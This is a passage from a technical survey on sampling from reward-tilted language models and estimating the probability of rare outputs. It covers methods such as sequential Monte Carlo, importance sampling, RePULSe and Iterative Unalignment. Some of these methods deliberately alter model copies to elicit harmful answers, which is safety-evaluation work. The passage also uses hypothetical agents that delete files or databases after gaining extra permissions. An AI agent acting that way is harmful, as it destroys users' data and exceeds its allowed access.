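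Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure how far an estimate is from consistency. If its value at each prefix is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of that average, no event's probability is off by more than $2\epsilon T$. For 500 tokens, this bound is trivial unless $\epsilon$ is below 0.001. The error can grow linearly in $T$, because the errors at all later steps can add up in the estimate for the first token. Zhu and Lu also prove that in the worst case, any sampler that can only draw steps from the reference model and query the estimate needs time of order $(1+\epsilon)^{2T/3}$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $T = 500$, that is about ten million.

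### Deleting tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the sampler delete tokens it has already chosen. Their algorithm, VGB, takes a random walk over partial texts. From a text $y$, it appends token $v$ with weight $\pi_0(v \mid y)\,\hat h(yv)$ or deletes the last token with weight $\hat h(y)$. Half the time it does nothing, which ensures that the walk converges.

Multiplying each weight by the reference probability of the text where the move starts gives the move from $y$ to $yv$ and the move back the same weight, $\pi_0(yv)\,\hat h(yv)$. A walk with this symmetry visits each text in proportion to the total rescaled weight of the moves out of it. A finished text $y$ has only the move back to its parent, with weight $\pi_0(y)\,\hat h(y)$. If the sampler uses the true $e^{r/\beta}$ for finished texts, they therefore appear in exactly the tilted proportions, even if the estimates for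 unfinished texts are poor.

Poor estimates slow the walk instead. If $\hat h$ is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of $h$, the walk settles after roughly $T^2(1+\epsilon)^4$ steps. It is then at a finished text with probability at least $1/(8(1+\epsilon)T)$, so the user may have to repeat it on the order of $T$ times. A known modification reduces the total to about $T^2$, which is still 250,000 steps for a text that ordinary sampling generates in 500. The walk can still work with the lagging estimate above, because it can at least use that estimate to check whether the last token was a mistake.

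In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished text, which is faster but loses the guarantee. Even so, when a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of their lengths was lower with VGB (69.8) than with token-by-token reweighting (92.2). The types of object in the test cases and the share of distinct ones were about the same with both methods.

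Another task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The usual method forbids any token that contains an "e" and otherwise follows the reference model, so it can reach a point where every natural continuation is forbidden. VGB can backtrack from there, and GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent, although the estimate of $h$ was just a constant raised to the power of the number of tokens remaining.

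### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Another remedy is to write many texts at once and move effort to the promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps $K$ partial outputs, called particles. Zhao and colleagues use it with learned estimates of $h$, their twist functions. The sampler first extends every particle by one token from a proposal $q$. It then gives each particle the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\hat h(y_{\le t})}{\hat h(y_{<t})},$$

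with $\hat h = 1$ before the first token and the true $e^{r/\beta}$ after the last. Finally it draws $K$ particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies the good ones and drops the bad ones, and the sampler goes on to the next token. Multiplying together the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of the partition function:

$$\hat Z = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^{(k)}.$$

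The average of $\hat Z$ over many runs is exactly $Z$, even with poor estimates. To see why, multiply the running product by the average of $h/\hat h$ over the current particles. Before the first token, the result is $h(\text{empty prefix}) = Z$. Extending a particle $y$ and applying its weight leaves $h/\hat h$ unchanged on average:

$$\sum_v q(v \mid y)\,\frac{\pi_0(v \mid y)}{q(v \mid y)}\,\frac{\hat h(yv)}{\hat h(y)}\,\frac{h(yv)}{\hat h(yv)} = \frac{1}{\hat h(y)}\sum_v \pi_0(v \mid y)\,h(yv) = \frac{h(y)}{\hat h(y)}.$$

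Resampling also leaves the overall average unchanged, because it picks particles in proportion to their weights. After the last token, $h/\hat h$ is 1, so only $\hat Z$ remains. The argument holds only if $\hat h$ and $q$ are positive wherever an output can still receive positive weight.

Poor estimates $\hat h$ increase the variance of the estimated event probability. In the three-token example, the event of at least two Bs has probability 0.028. Suppose that $\hat h$ is exact after the second token but gives an opening A the value 1 and an opening B the value 0.01, when the true values are 0.01 and 0.19. The reweighting rule at the start of this section is the proposal that minimizes the variance of the next weight for a given $\hat h$. Here it opens with B in only one of every 901 outputs on average. With 100 particles, 89% of runs contain no opening B, and all of those runs return an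 estimate of 0.00901. About 10% of runs contain one opening B and return 0.18. The estimate averages 0.028 over all runs, but an engineer who repeated the run five times would probably get 0.00901 each time and conclude that the method was very precise.

When an opening B does appear, its copies fill about 95 of the 100 places after the second token. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of resampling with replacement, which fills the places with dependent repeats where the weights are most uneven. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the sampled distribution is biased relative to the target for any finite number of particles, even though $\hat Z$ is unbiased.

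How many particles are enough? Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with $K$ particles drawn from the reference model, no event's probability is off by more than

$$T\sqrt{\frac{C\,(1 + D)}{K}},$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which tilting raises any next-token probability and $D$ measures the error in $\hat h$. With perfect estimates, $C = 2$ and 500 tokens, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 50 million particles. Zhu and Lu's bound gives 63 million for an estimate that is consistent to within 1 part in 500 and never more than doubles or halves at a token. Both numbers are sufficient and may be far from necessary, but "polynomial" can clearly still mean impractical.

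Golowich and colleagues show that this form of sequential Monte Carlo can need on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ particles even when $\hat h$ is perfect, although reweighting a single text would be exact in that case. Each particle's survival depends on the others, so chance differences within the group affect which ones survive. Golowich and colleagues avoid this with a modified algorithm that accepts or rejects each new token separately.

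In tests where Golowich and colleagues could compute the target, both $C$ (through a KL proxy) and the error in $\hat h$ predicted the sampling error well. On most of the 500 Math500 problems, 32 particles did at least as well as the best of 32 independent answers. But when they varied how sharply the process reward model separated good prefixes from bad on ten problems, the settings further from the target distribution often gave more correct answers. They suspect that exaggerated scores remove wrong partial solutions faster. This fits Christiano's doubt about whether a developer who wants right answers should want a posterior at all.

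### Bounding log Z from both sides

The logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log \hat Z$ is a lower bound on $\log Z$. With one particle, the shortfall is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the $K$ particles and keep it through every resampling step. The average of $\log \hat Z$ over such runs is at least $\log Z$, and with one particle the excess is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, q)$, so the gap between the bounds is the sum of the two divergences. With more particles, the gap is at least the sum of the same two divergences computed for the distribution of an output drawn from the final set, so a small gap guarantees that the sampler is close to the target.

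In the example with the misleading $\hat h$, one particle gives a lower bound of $-4.70$ and an upper bound of $0.41$, while the true $\log Z$ is $-3.58$. The gap of 5.1 nats shows an error that the sampler's own weights don't show in 900 of 901 outputs. The gap shows it because the planted sample comes from the target, where 68% of samples open with B.

But planting requires an exact target sample. Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a small story-writing model, where the event was a classifier giving the story a more than 99% probability of being toxic. Finding one exact sample by drawing stories from the reference model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance sampling from the reference model mostly found no toxic stories, while sequential Monte Carlo with the same proposal eventually gave tight bounds. Proposals built from the learned $\hat h$ gave tight bounds with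 orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no further difference.

A developer can also use the bounds to evaluate a fine-tuned model, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - J(\pi)/\beta$ and the objective $J(\pi)$ can be estimated from the model's own outputs. The table compares four ways of learning to sample on two tasks: a softer toxicity target and filling in 15 tokens before a given continuation.

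| Method | Toxic stories: $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ | Toxic stories: $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ | Infilling: $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ | Infilling: $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| DPG, which fits the model to target samples | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| $\hat h$ from contrasting target samples with its own | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
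| $\hat h$ from predicting how reference completions end (FUDGE) | 3.24 | 2.00 | 60.9 | 19.9 |

On toxic stories, PPO does best in the direction of KL divergence that it minimizes. It does worse than DPG and the contrastive method in the other direction, which reveals missing parts of the target distribution. FUDGE, which learns only from ordinary completions, does worst in both directions.

### Training against unlikely bad outputs

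A sampler that finds toxic stories can help a developer remove them. Standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output, so progress slows as bad outputs become rarer. If one output in a million is bad, only about one in a thousand batches of a thousand outputs will include a bad one.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to produce bad outputs. Its target distribution is proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\gamma}$, which shifts the main model's current distribution $\pi$ towards low reward, more strongly when $\gamma$ is smaller. They train the second model with a loss that penalizes missing parts of the target, to find as many kinds of bad output as possible. Their method, RePULSe, adds a term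 to ordinary reinforcement learning that lowers the main model's probability of these outputs.

The first test of RePULSe used two-token completions of "This man is a", for which the total probability of a list of bad words can be computed exactly. PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method reduced that probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

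Larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model generating up to 20 tokens and a one-billion-parameter Llama model generating up to 100. At low rates of bad outputs, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between those rates and the KL-regularized objective than standard methods, despite making half as many updates to the main model. It also seemed to better resist an automated search for harmful prompt suffixes, though that test covered only ten prompts. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, it did much worse than standard methods that made twice as many updates.

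The Llama results come from 50,000 test outputs per setting, too few to measure the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the work. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better optimization of the KL-regularized objective. At the penalty used for Llama, $\beta = 2$, exact tilting lowers the odds of an output with reward $-7$ relative to one with reward 3 by a factor of only $e^5 \approx 148$. If outputs with reward $-7$ are fairly common under the reference model, the tilted distribution keeps some of them, and a method that removes them moves away from that distribution.

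### A language model as its own h-function

Every KL-regularized language model already contains an estimate of $h$. Taking logarithms in the h-transform gives

$$\beta \log h(y_{<t}v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(v \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})} + \beta \log h(y_{<t}).$$

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method, KLQ, on this identity. The left side is a Q-value, the reinforcement learning term for the value of taking an action. KLQ computes it from the model's token probabilities and one extra output that estimates $\beta \log h$ at the current prefix. Training moves the Q-values towards a mixture of the final reward and the model's estimates at later tokens. Because the token probabilities are part of the Q-value, fitting it also trains the language model, without a separate policy update.

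These implicit estimates have an advantage over a separate verifier. Any language model that can write the same texts as $\pi_0$ is an exact tilt of $\pi_0$ for some reward, so its probabilities imply a consistent h-function. Rohatgi and colleagues think this may explain why implicit estimates guided generation better than explicit ones in earlier experiments, though the implicit ones may be harder to learn.

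KLQ and PPO are more similar than they first appear. Brown and colleagues prove that KLQ's idealized updates match those of a modified PPO that penalizes the KL divergence from the previous model. With 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, the two methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences on Reddit summarization and dialogue. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ's outputs won more often than PPO's at every penalty coefficient tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

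### Endings missing from the training data

All these methods learn $\hat h$ from examples, and rare endings may not be among them. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on 10,000 completions, and the ending of interest has probability $10^{-6}$. There is a 99% chance that none of the completions contains it, in which case every label is a failure and $\hat h = 0$ everywhere fits the data perfectly. With that estimate, VGB never enters the branches that lead to the ending, and sequential Monte Carlo drops them, so the proof that $\hat Z$ is unbiased no longer applies.

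A real network would output some small positive number, but the data barely constrain it. Ten thousand failures are only about 10% more likely if the true chance is $10^{-9}$ than if it is $10^{-5}$. The logarithms of these chances differ by 9.2, while the error assumed earlier was 0.01. Measuring accuracy on more reference completions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the prefixes that lead to the rare ending hardly affect the average. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average relative error under the reference model is not enough for any efficient sampler to come close to the target.

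A graded reward can help when bad outputs are rare. In a few early tests, RePULSe did worse when its second model targeted only outputs below a reward threshold. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the second model learns nothing from this target when no sample falls below the threshold, whereas the exponential weight is always largest for the worst output in the batch. They expect the problem to return with better reference models, which may produce too few bad outputs for the second model to learn from. The network can also generalize, so a verifier trained on ordinary insults may recognize a new one. But if a harmless-looking phrase sometimes leads the model to reveal a password, and no training completion shows this happening, nothing in the labels connects the phrase to the leak.

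## Estimating rare outputs by changing the sampler

When an ending is too rare to wait for, a developer can use importance sampling, with a proposal that produces the ending more often. This was easy in the three-token example, where every way of getting two Bs was easy to list. With a language model, the developer has to find a suitable proposal, and that proposal may miss some of the ways the ending can happen.

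### Why reweighting gives the right average

Let $E$ be the event, $p$ its probability under the reference model, and $q$ the proposal. Draw $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from $q$ and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_0(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}_E(y_i).$$

Both models assign an exact probability to any text, so the weights are easy to compute. The average value of each term is

$$\sum_{y:\,q(y)>0} q(y)\,\frac{\pi_0(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}_E(y) = \sum_{y \in E,\; q(y)>0} \pi_0(y).$$

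The proposal $q$ cancels, and the sum equals $p$ if $q$ gives positive probability to every output in $E$ that the reference model can produce. If $q$ gives any of these outputs probability zero, the estimate converges to a number below $p$, and drawing more samples will not reveal the error.

An unbiased estimate can be wrong almost every time, as with the misleading $\hat h$ in the three-token example. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files once in a million runs, and that 20% of these deletions come from a faulty cleanup script and 80% from a mistyped path. A proposal deletes the files in 90% of its outputs, nearly always through the script, and mistypes the path once in a million outputs. Suppose all outputs of the same type have the same weight.

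When each estimate uses 1,000 outputs from this proposal, 99.9% of estimates include no mistyped path. These estimates are near $2 \times 10^{-7}$, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of 1%. The other 0.1% usually include one mistyped path, which has weight 0.8 and raises the estimate to about $8 \times 10^{-4}$, 800 times the true value. The average over all estimates is $10^{-6}$, as expected in theory.

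Yang and colleagues, the developers of Iterative Unalignment, split the squared relative error into two parts. If the proposal produces the event with frequency $f$, then

$$\left(\text{relative error}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-f}{f} + \frac{\chi^2}{f}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid E)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid E)}{q(y \mid E)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The first part is small when the event is common under the proposal, and the second is small when the proposal keeps the reference model's proportions within the event. In the file example, the two parts are 0.11 and about 640,000, so the true relative error with 1,000 outputs is about 25. The relative error estimated from the samples is usually only 0.01, because they usually include no outputs that contribute to the second part.

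Huang (2013), in *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization*, recommends a proposal $q$ that keeps the ratio $\pi_0/q$ bounded. One way to bound it is to draw a tenth of the outputs from the reference model and compute the weights from the mixture's probabilities. No weight can then exceed 10, and the estimator needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain sampling. This would not help in the file example, because the proposal already mistypes the path slightly more often than the reference model does.

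### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal is the reference model conditioned on $E$, which nobody can build without already knowing $p$. The cross-entropy method looks for the nearest substitute within a family of proposals $q_\phi$ by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid E) \,\|\, q_\phi)$. Only one term of this divergence depends on $\phi$, so the method has to maximize the average of $\mathbf{1}_E(y) \log q_\phi(y)$ over the reference model's outputs. That average also depends on rare outputs, so the method approaches the event in stages. It needs a score $S(y)$ that measures progress, with $E$ the event that the score reaches a target. Starting from the reference model, it repeats these steps:

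1. Draw outputs from the current proposal $q_{\phi_k}$.
2. Set a threshold $\gamma_k$ that the best tenth of them reach, or use the target if that is lower.
3. Choose the next proposal by maximizing $\sum_i \frac{\pi_0(y_i)}{q_{\phi_k}(y_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{S(y_i) \ge \gamma_k\}\,\log q_\phi(y_i)$.
4. Stop once the threshold has reached the target, and use fresh outputs from the final proposal to estimate $p$.

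The earlier 100-token model writes B with probability 0.1 at each position, and the rare event is an output with at least 50 Bs. Suppose the family contains all models that write each token independently with the same chance of B. Huang proves that, among proposals with independent parts, the one closest to the conditioned distribution matches its frequencies at each position. Step 3 therefore sets the chance of B to the weighted share of Bs among the best outputs. With enough samples for accurate averages, the threshold rises through 14, 20, 26, 32, 38 and 44 and reaches 50 in the seventh round. The chance of B rises from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.32, 0.38, 0.44 and finally 0.50, which gives the efficient proposal discussed earlier for this event.

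This works because the number of Bs measures how close each failure came. A pass-or-fail score gives every failure the same value, so the method has no basis for changing the sampler until it draws a success by chance. A misleading score can be worse. If the score measures only progress towards the faulty script, each round makes the mistyped path rarer in the samples used for the next.

A developer can approach a tilted target distribution by lowering $\beta$ in stages. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends this tempering when the target is too far from the proposal for the number of samples available.

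### Effective sample size

People who use importance sampling often check the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. It equals $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. It is popular partly because the alternative is so difficult: *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating the estimator's variance is usually harder than estimating the original quantity.

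People usually interpret the effective sample size as roughly the number of direct draws from the target that the weighted samples are worth. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) doubt that the formula reasonably approximates this number, because its derivation relies on so many assumptions and approximations. One problem is that the formula ignores what the user wants to estimate. Plain sampling gives every output weight 1, so a thousand draws have an effective sample size of 1,000 even if none contains the event.

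Restricting the formula to outputs in the event fixes this but leaves a worse problem. In the file example, a typical set of 1,000 outputs contains about 900 deletions, all made through the script and with the same weight. The effective sample size is therefore about 900, the highest possible value, although the samples miss 80% of the event. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the calculation leaves out any outputs that the proposal did not draw.

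Other diagnostics catch some of the failures. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) estimates how heavy the tail of the weights is and finds the effective sample size highly unreliable for ordinary importance sampling when the tail is too heavy. When a method uses several proposals at once, they can collapse onto the same region while the weights still look balanced. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) detects this by counting the effectively distinct proposals. Neither check would find the mistyped path, because the observed weights have no tail and distinct proposals can all miss the same outputs.

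### Rare outputs over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a simplified problem in which only the input is random. The model always outputs its highest-scoring next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input leads it to output a particular token. They used small models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, English words and fragments of Python code, with each input token drawn independently.

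To get ground-truth probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in that many inputs, so its ground-truth estimate has a relative error of nearly 50%. Each estimation method got about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls, too few for most of the targets to appear even once under plain sampling.

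One importance sampler keeps the input tokens independent but favours those that tend to raise the target token's score. A second samples whole inputs from the tilted distribution, with the target's score as the reward, using a random walk that changes one token at a time. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that affect the score only when they appear together.

They also tried two ways to estimate the probability without finding an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the network's final internal state on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states to test. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

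The table shows the average loss $p/\hat p - \log(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

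Importance sampling did best, and the random walk did better on the larger models. But even its loss of 1.48 equals that of an estimate 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high. The losses also make every method look better than it is, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer facing an unknown risk would not have.

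Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that do not search for examples. If a model outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives $2^{-256}$, which is a good estimate. More samples improved their own version of this idea only up to a point, because its independence assumption still limits it.

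### Harmful answers to a fixed question

A deployed chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it samples its tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this produces a harmful answer. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries with no adversarial wording, and compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, with 10,000 ordinary samples per query. A separate model judged the answers.

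| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of percentages is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of queries even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, at least on that model's answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

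To avoid drawing 10,000 answers to every query, they altered copies of each model to give harmful answers more often, sampled from those copies, and weighted the answers by their probability under the original model. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven. They chose the strength with one round of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries, then used the same altered copy for every query.

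The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy on small sets of leading questions, and the gains were largest where the behaviour was rarest.

The ground truth for each harmful query was the count of harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples, and Angell and colleagues left out queries with a count of zero. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, the expected count is one, but the actual count is zero 37% of the time. At $10^{-5}$, a query is left out 90% of the time, and otherwise its ground-truth estimate is at least ten times too high. The comparison is convincing for probabilities of about one in a thousand and above, but it can't show whether the altered copies miss some kinds of harmful answer that are much rarer.

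This matters for the smallest estimates. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. Phi-4 may really be that safe on this query, or the estimate may be this low because the altered copy's harmful answers used wording that the original almost never uses, and the sample missed the harmful answers the original would give.

Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. They confirmed part of this by plain sampling on 100 queries. Sampled 100 times per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and 61% of their worst paraphrases. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for another.

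Angell and colleagues used the estimates to forecast the highest risk among $n$ future queries. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of queries have a risk no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. For example, if 1% of queries exceed $\tau$, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 63%. The forecasts were accurate on held-out data, but this was an easier test than entirely new topics would be. Angell and colleagues split the paraphrases at random, so the data used to make the forecasts usually included other versions of the held-out queries.

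### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities, down to $10^{-9}$, by choosing events whose probabilities they could check. In most of their 319 test cases, the event is that a particular token appears anywhere in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens of a story. In the others, three tokens appear together, or a simple classifier scores the text as profane. They tested GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion).

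Counting would take about $10^{11}$ outputs to measure a probability of $10^{-9}$ with 10% error. For single tokens there is a shortcut. At each position before token $v$ has appeared, the model's own probability for $v$ is the chance that it appears there for the first time. Adding these chances along an ordinary output gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_0(v \mid y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \notin y_{<t}\},$$

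whose average is exactly the probability of the event. Every output contributes a positive amount, even if $v$ never appears. With about a million outputs, the relative error was 1.3% for a token with probability $1.08 \times 10^{-9}$. Anyone who wanted these particular probabilities would use the shortcut. Yang and colleagues kept it for checking, and gave the competing methods only a yes-or-no answer about whether the event occurred.

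Iterative Unalignment trains a copy $q$ of the model to produce the event more often. It increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[S(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the score $S$ rewards progress towards the event. This has the same form as KL-regularized alignment, with $S$ as the reward and $\lambda$ as $\beta$. If $S$ were 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, the exact optimum would make an excellent proposal, because tilting leaves the proportions within the event unchanged and all successful outputs then have equal weights. But an event that never occurs in training gives the copy nothing to learn from. For single tokens, Yang and colleagues use the average log-probability that the copy gives to the target token. This score changes as the copy changes, so the result isn't a tilt for any fixed reward.

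The penalty $\lambda$ rises automatically during training when the effective sample size is too low, meaning that the copy has concentrated on a few ways of producing the event. It falls when the copy can move further from the original model. Yang and colleagues say that a high effective sample size does not prove coverage. They also considered penalizing the $\chi^2$ term in the error formula directly, but its largest contributions come from outputs that the copy rarely draws, so estimates of it are least reliable when coverage is worst.

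For GPT-2 stories of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, about 1,100 samples from the trained copy were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed 92 million. The trained copy took about 37 minutes of computing time, including training, compared with 25 days for plain sampling. For events in this range, it reduced computing time by an average factor of more than 800 at all three lengths and every accuracy tested.

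With 128 samples after training, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude over the 60 GPT-2 events with probability below $10^{-7}$. For an event with probability $10^{-8}$, an error of that size means 95% of estimates fall between about $7 \times 10^{-10}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. These estimates are rough, but plain sampling with 128 samples would almost certainly estimate the probability as zero.

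The factor-of-ten standard partly explains the huge savings. Plain sampling needs about $3/p$ draws to meet it, just enough to see the event at least once 95% of the time. The standard also allows poor coverage, so the file-deletion proposal would pass because nearly all its estimates are too low by only a factor of five.

Yang and colleagues had a good reason not to use squared relative error, the more common measure. An underestimate can contribute at most 1 to it, while rare overestimates can contribute millions and may not appear in a test. In one of their examples, a token with probability around $10^{-10}$ had the worst estimates, mostly far too low, but also the largest apparent improvement over plain sampling.

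The advantage shrank for harder events. When three tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the largest saving was 2,090-fold in samples, or 35-fold in computing time including training. When the tokens could appear in any order, these savings fell to 196-fold and 11-fold because the copy had to cover every ordering. Training is not worthwhile for common events. For an ordered event with probability 0.0026, the whole procedure took about 59 times as long as plain sampling. Gemma-2 also needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 at the same length and similar rarity.

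Cross-entropy methods did much worse on the same events. One version weighted its samples correctly, but two of the three target tokens appeared only once each in 64,000 draws from the final proposal. Another version left out the weights and gave large savings on some short texts, but none measurable at 50 tokens. Iterative Unalignment also reached events that a path-sampling method never found.

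### Examples, scores and ground truth

These methods differ in what a developer must have before starting, and the studies differ in how well they could check the results.

| Study | What is random | Needed in advance | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The input | The model's score for the target token | Counts in 4.3 billion inputs |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to a fixed query | Examples of the behaviour, and successes with which to choose the altered copy | Counts in 10,000 answers |
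| Yang and colleagues | The continuation of a fixed prompt | A score that rises towards the event | Next-token probabilities for token events, counts for profanity |

Examples of harmful answers in general are easy to get, because developers have plenty of them, but examples of a failure that nobody has seen are hard to get. The contrastive training that Zhao and colleagues use to estimate the h-function also needs examples when the reward is pass-or-fail, because it learns from outputs that pass.

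Iterative Unalignment replaces the examples with a score, which the developer has to invent. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary condition of the event. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting a database, the score could reward any attempt to delete one. Many attempts would fail for lack of permission. These would waste samples but do no other harm, because the estimate counts only outputs in which the whole event occurs. In a small test with a copy trained for a single token, errors grew as the event differed more from what the score rewarded.

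A score that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the agent could also destroy the database by overwriting it, a score for delete commands would not count overwriting, and the KL penalty would not correct for the omission.

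## Estimating rare outputs with the original sampler

A developer can leave the model's probabilities unchanged and select which texts it continues, instead of building a proposal. The developer pauses generation now and then, copies the unfinished texts that seem likely to produce the event, drops some of the others, and resumes generation.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose an event has probability $10^{-6}$ and a score measures how far a text has progressed towards it. The developer sets levels so that a text that has reached one level goes on to the next with probability 0.1. The event is the sixth level, so

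$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{6} \Pr(\text{reach level } j \mid \text{reached level } j-1) = 0.1^6.$$

The developer starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach level one. The next 1,000 runs start from copies of those 100 unfinished texts, and the developer repeats this at each level up to the event. The product of the six success fractions estimates $p$.

If all the runs were independent, each fraction would have a squared relative error of $0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000) = 0.009$. Six of these add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million outputs for the same accuracy, and 6,000 plain samples would have a 99.4% chance of containing no event.

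In practice, the 1,000 runs at level two are not independent, because they share about 100 starting texts. This does little harm if those texts all have the same chance of success. But suppose only 1% of the texts that reach level one can lead to the event. Then there is a 37% chance that none of the starting texts can, in which case the final estimate is zero however many runs follow.

The best score is therefore the h-function, or anything that ranks texts in the same order. In the 100-token model that writes B with probability 0.1, where the event is at least 50 Bs, a score that uses both the number of Bs so far and the number of tokens left is better than the number of Bs alone. Counting only Bs puts a text with ten Bs after 20 tokens at the same level as a text with ten Bs after 40 tokens, although the first is about three million times as likely to reach 50.

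### Choosing the score by large deviations

Dean and Dupuis worked out what the score must satisfy in a version of splitting where every run that reaches a new level turns into $R$ copies, each with $1/R$ of its weight. The total weight that reaches the event is an unbiased estimate of $p$. They study processes whose chance of success from a state $x$ shrinks as $e^{-nW(x)}$ when $n$, a measure of rarity, grows. Let $V(x)$ be the score, here a distance still to go, and let the levels be $\Delta/n$ apart. A run from $x$ has to pass $nV(x)/\Delta$ levels, so the average number of copies that reach the event is about

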